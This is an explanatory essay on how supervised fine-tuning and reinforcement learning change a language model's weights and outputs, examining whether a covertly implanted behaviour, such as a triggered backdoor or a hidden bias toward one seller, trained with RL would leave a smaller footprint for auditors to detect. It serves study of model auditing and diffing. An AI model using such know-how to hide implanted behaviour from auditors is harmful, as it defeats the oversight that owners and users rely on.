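# Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the traces an implanted behaviour leaves in a model

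## Two ways to train a model, and what an auditor can compare

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Billions of stored numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer questions, decline some requests and work through problems. Two methods dominate this later training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

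Researchers who compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) found that the two methods differ in how many weights they change and how much they change the outputs. An auditor checking a model for a secretly trained behaviour often looks for what training changed. If RL changes less, a secret behaviour trained with RL might be harder to find.

### The stages of training

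Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals, an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook on the later stages, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. SFT then teaches the question-and-answer format. It uses the same loss function as pretraining (the quantity that training reduces) but counts only the tokens of the answer, so the model does not learn to predict users' questions. Preference training, which uses pairs or labels of better and worse answers, and RL come after SFT.

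The proportions of SFT and RL have shifted over the years. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 SFT examples, then a reward model (a second model that learns from human comparisons to score answers), then RL against those scores. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and RL on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, a long RL run, SFT again on about 800,000 examples (mostly filtered answers from the RL-trained model), and a last round of RL. Several recipes of 2026 finish by merging specialist models into one. A finished model has therefore usually been through both methods, sometimes more than once, and "an RL model" nearly always means a model trained with SFT and then RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining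 to RL, is a rare exception.

### The two loss functions

Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to that answer. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\big[\log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

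The symbol E stands for an average over whatever its subscript lists. Both losses take prompts from a dataset D and contain log π(y|x), so lowering either one means changing the probability of particular answers.

One visible difference is the factor A(x,y), the advantage, which compares an answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem, one right (score 1) and three wrong (score 0). A common rule subtracts from each score the average of the other three. The right answer then gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one gets −1/3, so training raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong ones. SFT has no term that pushes down the probability of wrong answers.

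The more consequential difference is the source of the answers, shown by the subscript. In SFT they come from π<sub>β</sub>, a fixed outside source, and may be answers the model would almost never have written. In RL they come from π, the model in training. It answers a batch of prompts, the answers are scored, the weights change, and the changed model writes the next batch. Training on answers sampled from the current model is called on-policy, where "policy" is the RL word for the model's way of choosing outputs.

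To find out which of the two differences does the work, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on science questions with four objectives that cover every combination:

| Objective | Whose answers | Pushes wrong answers down? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | an outside source | no |
| SimPO, a preference method | an outside source | yes |
| "1–0 Reinforce" | the model's own | no |
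| GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm | the model's own | yes |

The two on-policy objectives behaved alike, and so did SFT and SimPO. For the same gain on the new task, the on-policy pair kept older skills better and changed the outputs less. Lowering the probability of bad answers made little difference, which contradicts Song Lai and colleagues, who had attributed RL's advantage to it that same year. The four-way comparison points to on-policy training as the likelier cause, but it covers only one task and one small model, so it doesn't settle how general the effect is.

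### "RL or SFT" and "on-policy or not"

The names of the methods do not line up neatly with the source of the answers, and two cases make the trouble plain.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, each with a chosen answer y<sub>c</sub> and a rejected one y<sub>r</sub>, and on a frozen copy of the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)\right]$$

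Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss keeps the trained model close to the starting model. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability, relative to the starting model, faster than the rejected one. Training involves no sampling. The pairs are usually collected beforehand, often from other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen answers came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a tiny one.

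Sources disagree on whether DPO is RL. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, count it among seven RL algorithms, but mark four of the seven (DPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO) as not on-policy. Lambert puts those four in a separate family because they use no RL optimiser. The term "on-policy" is also used inconsistently. Lambert describes the preference data of Tülu 3 as on-policy because some of the answers came from the model that was to be trained, while Mukherjee and colleagues mark the same stage as not on-policy because no new answers were sampled during training. The stricter usage is more helpful for comparing methods.

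The opposite case is SFT on the model's own accepted answers, also known as rejection sampling. The developer samples perhaps ten to thirty answers to each prompt from the starting model, ranks them with a reward model, and runs ordinary SFT on the best. If the developer samples new answers after every update, the procedure is identical to the "1–0 Reinforce" objective in the table, which counts as RL. If the developer samples only once, the answers become slightly less representative of what the model would write as training changes it. Standard RL has a milder form of the same problem, since developers commonly take one to four update steps on each batch before sampling a new one. Training can therefore be more or less on-policy, depending on how often the developer samples new answers.

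Mukherjee and colleagues found that how many weights changed depended on the training data. SFT on the model's own accepted answers left most weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unfamiliar to the model changed nearly all of them.

### Checkpoints, weights and activations

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. The base checkpoint is the copy saved just before the training stage under study, and the weight difference is the trained model's weights minus the base checkpoint's. If that stage is RL after SFT, the base checkpoint is the SFT model, not the pretrained one.

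In full fine-tuning the training procedure may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, restricts it. The weights of a model sit in large matrices, and LoRA leaves each original matrix W frozen and learns a correction that is the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the LoRA rank is 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and the rank of the product BA cannot exceed 16. LoRA can still alter almost every entry of W, because BA generally has very few zero entries. Conversely, a change that touches only the diagonal of W alters 4,096 entries, about one in four thousand, but can have full rank.

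Activations are the numbers that a network's layers pass along while it processes a particular text. Unlike weights, they change from one prompt to the next, so a comparison of two models' activations depends on which texts the investigator runs through the models.

### KL divergence

For outputs the usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Its unit, when the logarithm is the natural one, is the nat:

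$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it depends on their order. Take a request that the base checkpoint refuses 99 times in 100, and suppose that after training the model refuses it only half the time. With the base checkpoint first,

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

With the trained model first,

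0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

The second figure is larger because it weights each outcome by its probability under the trained model, which now often complies, while the base checkpoint hardly ever did. Shenfeld and colleagues call the version with the base checkpoint first "forward" and the other "reverse". Nobody can sum over all possible answers to a real prompt, so investigators sample answers from whichever distribution comes first and average the difference between the two log-probabilities. This requires probabilities from both models.

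KL divergence also helps compare the two losses. Lambert, following work by Chen and colleagues, shows that the SFT loss equals KL(π<sub>⋆</sub>‖π) plus a constant, where π<sub>⋆</sub> is the distribution that the example answers come from. RL with a penalty for moving away from a reference model minimises the reverse, KL(π‖π<sub>⋆</sub>), where π<sub>⋆</sub> is now the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-scoring answers. SFT therefore penalises the model for giving low probability to the example answers, while RL penalises it for producing answers that score badly. The RL result holds only with the penalty term, which many recipes for reasoning models have dropped.

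### Implants and auditors

An implant is a behaviour or disposition that someone deliberately trains into a model and conceals from its owners or users. Unwanted behaviour that arises as a by-product of training, such as flattery, is not an implant.

Some implanted behaviours appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a date or the name of a company. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code unless the prompt mentions one particular firm. Other implants are dispositions that are always present, such as an assistant's slight preference for one seller whenever it recommends a product.

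The distinction matters for any measurement on outputs. If a trigger produces the shift of 1.61 nats computed above and appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, the average divergence over ordinary prompts is about 0.000016 nats, which is too small to notice. If a leaning assistant names the favoured seller 60% of the time, and its base checkpoint did so 50% of the time, the divergence is only 0.02 nats. But it is present on every such question, so putting several hundred of them to both models would probably reveal it. The difference in weights exists even if nobody types the trigger.

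An auditor, meaning whoever checks the model, may work with quite different materials:

- **Outputs only.** The auditor sends prompts and reads answers, as any customer of a chat service can. Rare triggers are a matter of luck or good guessing.
- **The final weights.** The auditor can also read the probability of every next token, record activations and train the model further, but has nothing to show which of its features are new.
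- **The final weights and the base checkpoint.** The auditor can subtract one set of weights from the other, compare activations on the same text and compute KL divergence in either order. Finding out what training changed in this way is known as model diffing.

Most measurements of a training stage's footprint, meaning the measurable changes it makes to weights, activations or outputs, need an earlier checkpoint to compare against. Mukherjee and colleagues could make theirs largely because developers had published checkpoints from before and after training. It also matters which earlier checkpoint the auditor has, because a comparison with only the pretrained model mixes an implant's changes with those from all the legitimate SFT that came after pretraining.

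### The argument in four steps

The case for thinking that RL implants are harder to find runs as follows:

1. RL changes fewer weights than SFT does.
2. RL moves a model's outputs less than SFT does.
3. Smaller changes are harder to detect.
4. An implant inherits the footprint of the method that installed it.

If all four hold, an auditor should miss a behaviour hidden with RL more often than the same behaviour hidden with SFT.

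The claims about weights and about outputs are separate and matter to different auditors, since a low count of changed weights doesn't hinder someone who only reads the model's answers. They also rest on different evidence. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the low count in their own RL runs to rounding in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format in which they stored the weights. The claim about detection treats the size of a change as a single scale, but a change can affect few weights and still involve many independent directions.

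Inheritance is the least certain link, because Mukherjee and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues studied ordinary training on tasks such as mathematics, science questions and tool use, not implants. RL can strengthen only answers that a model already gives occasionally. A behaviour that the base checkpoint never shows would probably need some SFT first, and the model would then carry the traces of both. It is also unclear what should count as the "method". In the hard cases that the two papers examined, the size of the change varied with whose answers the model trained on, so an SFT implant built from the model's own answers might leave the smaller footprint that the argument attributes only to RL.

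## Update sparsity: how many stored weights change

The claim that RL changes fewer weights than SFT comes from a simple count. An investigator takes the checkpoints from before and after a training stage, compares them weight by weight, and works out what share of the weights stayed the same. That share is the update sparsity of the stage. If θ⁰ and θ¹ are the n weights before and after, then

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0,\theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1-\theta^0\rVert_0}{n}$$

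where ‖·‖₀ counts the entries that differ from zero. If training changes 1.4 billion of a model's 7 billion weights, the update sparsity is 80%. The word "sparse" describes only the change. The trained model still uses all 7 billion weights.

### Counts from public checkpoints

Mukherjee and colleagues counted the unchanged weights in models that developers had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In ten models that had gone through what they class as RL, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were the same before and after that stage. In the three SFT stages they checked, 6% to 15% stayed the same.

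The gap remained even after long training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through more than 8,000 steps of RL and still kept 86.0% of its original weights. The same researchers measured update sparsity at 21 checkpoints from a single run of PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that rewards intermediate reasoning steps as well as final answers. Sparsity fell during the run, then levelled off at around 80%. The changed weights were spread across the network, with a similar share in almost every matrix. The exception was the layer normalisation weights (a small set of scaling factors), which hardly changed.

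Mukherjee and colleagues count preference training as RL, so six of their ten RL models learned from answers collected beforehand. Those six kept 86% of their weights unchanged on average, against 78% for the four that trained on-policy. These figures suggest that sampling from the current model is not what makes an update sparse. But the ten models differ in size, data and number of steps, so I wouldn't read much into the two averages. The range also depends on which models one includes. The paper's appendix lists a further Mistral model, trained with the preference method ORPO, that kept only 53.2% unchanged.

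### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights matter. They trained a model normally and noted which weights changed. They then repeated the run from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but froze the weights that had not changed in the first run. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

The restricted runs scored at least as well as the ordinary ones. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9% over five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3% for the ordinary version. The restricted PRIME model solved 72.2% of 500 maths problems, compared with 69.8%, a difference of 12 problems that could easily be chance. The researchers found that 94.0% of the weights matched between the two versions for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and concluded that the restricted run produces nearly the same model.

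This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the weights outside the chosen set agree automatically. The ordinary run left them unchanged and the restricted run froze them. If the DPO run left about 81% of the weights unchanged, as the published Tülu 3 8B model did, then 81 of the 94 points are automatic, and about two-thirds of the weights that could have differed agreed. Mukherjee and colleagues add that the agreement reaches 100% if one ignores differences of up to 0.0001. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was at most 0.0000005 in both experiments, so a weight would need about 200 full steps in one direction to move by 0.0001.

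### Overlap between runs

Separate training runs from the same starting model change more of the same weights than chance would predict. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B twice with DPO, varying only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, 1.6 times the 36.7% expected by chance. With different training data, the overlap was 1.8 times chance. It was 2.6 times chance between a DPO run and a PRIME run that differed in seed, data and algorithm, though that pair started from another model.

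Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found much the same in five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. In the thirteenth layer, 55 to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37 to 47% expected if the changes had been independent.

Some overlap is likely if certain weights change more easily than others, whatever the training data. The number format of the stored weights gives a reason to expect such differences.

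### SFT on familiar answers, DPO on unfamiliar ones

One experiment separates the effect of the training method from that of the data. Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the model's own accepted answers, and 91.2% of the weights stayed the same, more than in eight of their ten RL models. They also checked a model that another group had trained with RAFT++, an iterated version in which the model writes new answers as training proceeds, and found that 69.4% of its weights stayed the same.

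In the opposite case, DPO was run without the usual SFT on the same data beforehand, so the training answers were unfamiliar to the model. Two models trained this way kept 6.8% and 7.7% of their weights unchanged, about the same as after ordinary SFT. Tülu 3 8B, which had SFT before its DPO stage, kept 81.4% unchanged.

So the label "RL" does not predict update sparsity. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the main factor is how close the training answers are to what the model would have written itself. They also tested a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model and found that it had little effect. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

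The RAFT++ result fits their explanation badly. RAFT++ trains on answers closer to the current model than a single round of sampling can provide, so closeness alone would predict fewer changed weights. It changed 30.6% of them, against 8.8% for the single round. The two runs came from different groups and may well have differed in length and learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues name the number of steps as a second important factor. They also acknowledge that fully controlled experiments were too expensive and that they sometimes had to use public checkpoints. The exact training settings of those checkpoints are not always available.

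### How bfloat16 rounds away small changes

All the checkpoints in that study were in bfloat16, which uses one bit for the sign of a number, eight for its exponent and seven for the fraction. Seven fraction bits give 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the spacing grows with the size of the number. The spacing is about 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16.

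Between 1/16 and 1/8, bfloat16 values are 0.0625/128, or about 0.00049, apart, so the available values nearest to 0.1 are 0.0996, 0.1001 and 0.1006. Training software commonly keeps a precise 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 each time the model runs. If a weight starts at 0.1001 and each training step moves the master copy by 0.000003, a typical amount in RL, the rounded value changes only when the master copy has moved more than half a spacing, or 0.00024. That takes about 81 steps in the same direction. If the steps go back and forth, the rounded value may never change.

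Some software keeps no master copy and adds each step directly to the bfloat16 weight. Rounding then cancels each step before the next one is added, so this weight would stay at 0.1001 however long the training lasted.

Smaller weights change more easily. At 0.01 the rounded value changes after about 10 steps of the same size, and at 1 it takes about 1,300. This may be why layer normalisation weights hardly change, since they are usually much larger than the entries of the big matrices. The number of fraction bits matters just as much, as the same calculation for a weight near 0.1 in four formats makes clear:

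| Format | Fraction bits | Spacing near 0.1 | Steps of 0.000003 before the stored value changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.000000007 | 1 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.00006 | about 10 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.00049 | about 81 |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 3 | 0.0078 | about 1,300 |

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training in float32, a finer format. According to Zhu and colleagues, who cite the result, the sparsity mostly vanished and the model performed no better. In float32, then, RL changes nearly all the weights, most of them by very little. This suggests that training did push many of the "unchanged" weights in a bfloat16 checkpoint, but not far enough to reach the next value the format can store.

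### A comparison that fits the format

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance suits bfloat16 badly. Weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 differ by less than the tolerance and therefore count as equal, although one is twice the other and about 134 bfloat16 spacings lie between them. Their replacement scales the tolerance with the weight. A weight w counts as unchanged from ŵ if

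$$|\hat{w} - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat{w}|)$$

Any two different bfloat16 values are more than 0.39% apart, relative to the larger one, so an equality test with a 0.1% margin passes only when the stored bits are identical.

Zhu and colleagues also give an example of the opposite error, in which two numbers just above 1,024 differ by 0.001 and yet round to the same bfloat16 value. This can't happen if both checkpoints are already in bfloat16, because the two stored numbers would then be identical. For the models of Mukherjee and colleagues, the fixed tolerance can only overstate how many weights stayed the same. Their appendix repeats the count with a tolerance of 0.00000001, which makes the comparison exact for practically every weight:

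| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

On the exact count, some figures hardly change, but four of the twelve models in the appendix lose 24 to 30 percentage points. The twelve then range from 50% to 88%, still far above SFT's 6% to 15%, which a stricter test could only lower.

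With their own test and a newer set of models, Zhu and colleagues found 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged after SFT and 36.3% to 91.7% after RL. Eleven of their fifteen comparisons:

| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B, SFT version | SFT | 18.8% |
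| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-14B, RL version | RL | 68.3% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | RL | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RL | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | RL | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | RL, maths | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B | RL, code | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL | RL, mixed tasks | 38.4% |
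| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | RL, mixed tasks | 36.3% |

The two UniReason models make the cleanest comparison, because SFT and RL started from the same model and reached similar performance in maths. RL left more than three times as many weights unchanged. However, the two runs may still have differed in learning rate or number of steps. The last four rows, all from one starting model, suggest how much such settings matter. The NV-ProRL models have the lowest figures of the four, and they come from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks.

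### Gradients and learning rates

The sources disagree about what happens to the weights that look unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues believe that RL never updates most of them. They estimate that in the PRIME run, 72% of the weights never received an update, 8% received updates that cancelled out, and the remaining 20% ended up changed. But they inferred this from saved checkpoints, where a weight that moved by less than the rounding threshold looks the same as one that did not move.

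Measuring the gradient avoids this problem. The gradient gives the direction and strength with which a batch of training data pushes each weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, recorded gradients while training five models on maths problems with GRPO. The models came from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and had 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value.

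That second figure describes a single step, so it is not comparable with the counts for whole training runs, where changes accumulate. If every step changed a random 1% of the weights, fewer than 2% would remain untouched after 400 steps. Published RL models retain far more of their original weights, so successive steps must tend to change the same weights again or undo earlier changes. The PRIME checkpoints support this. About 7% of the weights differed between one saved checkpoint and the next, yet only 28% changed at any point over the 20 intervals.

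The link between dense gradients and sparse changes is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Nearly all language model training uses a version of Adam, which moves each weight by

$$\Delta w = \text{learning rate} \times \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v a running average of their squares. If the gradient is steady, m/√v equals 1, and the step is as large as the learning rate whether the gradient itself is big or small. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight barely moves.

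Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, at a learning rate of 0.000003, a single step is unlikely to change the bfloat16 value of any weight larger than about 0.0008. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in their five models are above this threshold, and the median weight is 13 to 23 times larger than it. Smaller weights often stay unchanged too because their gradients fluctuate, which would explain why the measured share of unchanged weights is nearer 99%.

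If this is right, the learning rate should control update sparsity, and there is direct evidence that it does. Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate gradually over the first 20 steps of each run. The share of weights left unchanged by a step fell from nearly 100% to a low of about 98% just as the learning rate reached its full value, then settled at 99% or slightly more. They found the same relation when they compared runs with different learning rates. Zhu and colleagues report that the sparsity largely disappeared when they increased the learning rate in their RL runs.

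Developers cannot raise the learning rate very far in practice. Rates above about 0.000005 made Miahi and Belilovsky's RL runs unstable, and RL generally uses lower rates than SFT for this reason. Part of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the learning rate rather than from rewards or from whose answers the model trains on. We can't tell how large that part is from the public checkpoints. Measuring it would take a run of each method at the same learning rate, for the same number of steps and in the same format.

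There may be a way to reconcile this with the SFT and DPO controls. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that answers the model already finds likely require little change to the weights. Under Adam, a small gradient doesn't by itself produce a small step, because dividing by √v removes the gradient's scale, but a gradient that keeps changing sign does. Perhaps unfamiliar answers push a weight in the same direction batch after batch, so the steps add up, while familiar answers push it back and forth. If so, both the source of the answers and the rounding would affect how many stored weights change. Comparing how often gradients change sign under each kind of data would test this conjecture.

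Miahi and Belilovsky varied how often the model wrote new answers. When it did so only once every 32 steps, each step still left more than 98.5% of the weights unchanged. But answers from 31 small steps ago are still close to what the current model would write, so this shows only that sparse updates don't require perfectly on-policy sampling.

Rounding doesn't explain everything either. Zhu and colleagues note that their software kept the optimiser's running averages in float32, but the visible changes still fell in the same bands of rows and columns in run after run. They attribute the pattern to the structure of the pretrained matrices, which in their theory steers RL away from the most important directions. Low-magnitude weights also changed more often than chance would predict, as expected from rounding.

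### What an auditor can learn from a count

An auditor who has both checkpoints can tell with certainty that something changed. Even if 96% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model are identical to the base checkpoint's, 280 million are not. A sparse update therefore hides the fact of further training no better than a dense one does. The auditor can't tell from the count what the model learned, because an implant and a harmless improvement in arithmetic could change the same number of weights.

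The rounding doesn't hide any part of an implant from an auditor who examines the weights the model runs from. If those weights are in bfloat16, any new behaviour must come from the stored values that differ. Miahi and Belilovsky relied on this when they trained 7-billion-weight models over the public internet. They sent only the changed bfloat16 values to the machines that ran the model, about 108 megabytes each time instead of 14 gigabytes, and those machines rebuilt the weights bit for bit. The auditor does need to know which file is in use, because a developer who runs the model from a float32 master copy has a slightly different model from the bfloat16 release.

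Both checkpoints should be in the same format before they are compared. If the base checkpoint is in float32 and the trained one in bfloat16, rounding alone will make almost every weight differ, so both should be rounded to the coarser format. The same RL run can show close to 0% of weights unchanged in float32 and well over half unchanged in bfloat16, and the share would be higher still in coarser formats. The comparison should also be exact, because a fixed tolerance misses changes to the smallest weights, which change most easily in bfloat16.

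The number of changed weights is poor evidence of how a model was trained. If 90% of the weights are unchanged, the developer may have used RL at an ordinary learning rate, SFT on the model's own accepted answers, or a short, gentle run of almost any kind. If 5% are unchanged, SFT on outside answers is the most likely explanation, but DPO on unfamiliar data gives the same figure. To infer the method from the count, an auditor would need the learning rate, the number of steps and the training format, which are in the developer's training records but not in the weights.

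The positions of the changed weights might be more useful than their number. Runs on quite different data change many of the same weights, so a large part of the pattern must come from the starting model. An auditor could train the base checkpoint on harmless data, note which weights change, and look more closely at the other weights that changed in the suspect model. Whether an implant would show up there is untested, and it might not, because the large overlap between runs means that implant training and ordinary training may well change the same weights.

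The number of stored weights that change is also not a good measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether update sparsity, the magnitude of the weight change or the rank of the gradient could predict how much a model forgets of its older skills. None of the three tracked forgetting consistently across their experiments, but KL divergence from the base model on the new task did.

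## Size, rank and direction of the weight change

Two updates to a matrix can leave the same share of weights unchanged but differ in how far they move the others, how many independent directions they involve, and whether those directions were already prominent in the original matrix.

### A small example

A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this operation into separate channels. Each channel picks out one direction in the input, multiplies that part by a number called the singular value, and sends the result along one direction in the output. The channels with the largest singular values have the greatest effect, and their directions are the principal directions of the matrix. In this matrix the channels are simply the four axes:

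$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 5 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The usual measure of a weight change's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the change's squared entries. All four changes below have a norm of 0.2, under 2% of the norm of W.

| Change to W | Entries changed | Frobenius norm | Rank | Effect on the channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
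| Add 0.1 to each diagonal entry | 4 of 16 | 0.2 | 4 | strengthens all four |
| Add 0.05 to every entry | 16 of 16 | 0.2 | 1 | strengthens all four and mixes them |
| Add 0.2 to the top-left entry | 1 of 16 | 0.2 | 1 | strengthens the strongest, from 10 to 10.2 |
| Add 0.2 to the bottom-right entry | 1 of 16 | 0.2 | 1 | strengthens the weakest, from 1 to 1.2 |

Adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the weight matrix is a sparse change of full rank, while adding 0.05 to every entry is a dense change of rank one. The two single-entry changes have the same size and rank and differ only in direction, but one adds 2% to its channel and the other adds 20%.

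Rank is a crude measure because it counts weak and strong directions equally. If the four diagonal entries grow by 0.2, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001, the change has rank four, although nearly all of it is in one direction. The stable rank accounts for strength by dividing the squared Frobenius norm by the square of the largest singular value. It is 4 for the even diagonal change and almost exactly 1 for the uneven one.

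### The rank of real updates

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL updates in full fine-tuning had about 99% of the maximum rank. LoRA limits the rank of an update, so a rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has at most 0.4% of the maximum, whether it is trained with SFT or RL. RL does not need high-rank updates to work. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which RL with very low-rank LoRA, even rank one, could match full fine-tuning.

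Rounding can also raise the rank. Storing W plus the dense rank-one change in bfloat16 rounds 10.05 to 10.0625 and 1.05 to 1.046875, and the difference from W then has rank four. Some of the 99% may come from this rounding. For the same reason, an auditor comparing a merged LoRA model with its base checkpoint in bfloat16 shouldn't expect a difference of exactly rank 16.

An RL update can have nearly full rank and still have much of its size in a few directions. Stable rank measures this concentration. A stable rank of 11 means that the strongest direction accounts for one-eleventh of the change's squared size. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured the stable rank of weight changes in 12 training pipelines from eight model families. In ten of them, RL or preference training followed SFT. The changes from that later stage had stable ranks of 11 to 89, in matrices whose full rank is often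 in the thousands. The SFT changes ranged from 11 to 382 and had the higher stable rank in eight of the ten pipelines. In the other two, the later stage was DPO.

### Why RL might avoid the principal directions

Zhu and colleagues explain the location of RL's changes with what they call three gates.

The first is a limit on each step. RL trains on the model's own answers, and common algorithms clip the update so that the probability of those answers can't change much at once. The outputs after one step therefore stay close, in KL divergence, to those before it. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the outputs are to each direction of change. If the divergence is at most K, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then approximately

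$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

With K = 0.005 nats, a step can be 0.1 long where the sensitivity is 1, but only 0.01 long where it is 100.

This difference leads to the second gate. Pretraining has made the outputs far more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, so under the same KL limit a step can go further in the less sensitive ones. Zhu and colleagues argue that the principal directions are among the most sensitive, and that RL steps therefore go in other directions. The third gate is rounding in bfloat16, which hides the smallest changes.

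The inequality limits only the size of a single step. Thousands of small steps can add up, and in the group's RL run without a KL penalty, divergence from the base model rose steadily. Any sufficiently gentle SFT step would satisfy the same limit. The group found the same pattern of changes in models trained with DPO and SimPO, which learn from preference pairs collected beforehand, so the pattern doesn't require on-policy sampling.

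### Rotation, spectrum and principal weights

Zhu and colleagues measured how far training turns the principal directions by taking the angles between the strongest channels before and after training. They also measured how much the list of singular values, called the spectrum, shifted relative to its original length. They did this for an SFT-then-RL pipeline on Qwen3-8B-Base, a long RL run on a 1.5-billion-weight model, and the separate SFT and RL versions of UniReason-14B. RL left the spectrum almost unchanged and turned the principal directions very little, while SFT turned them substantially more and visibly changed the spectrum.

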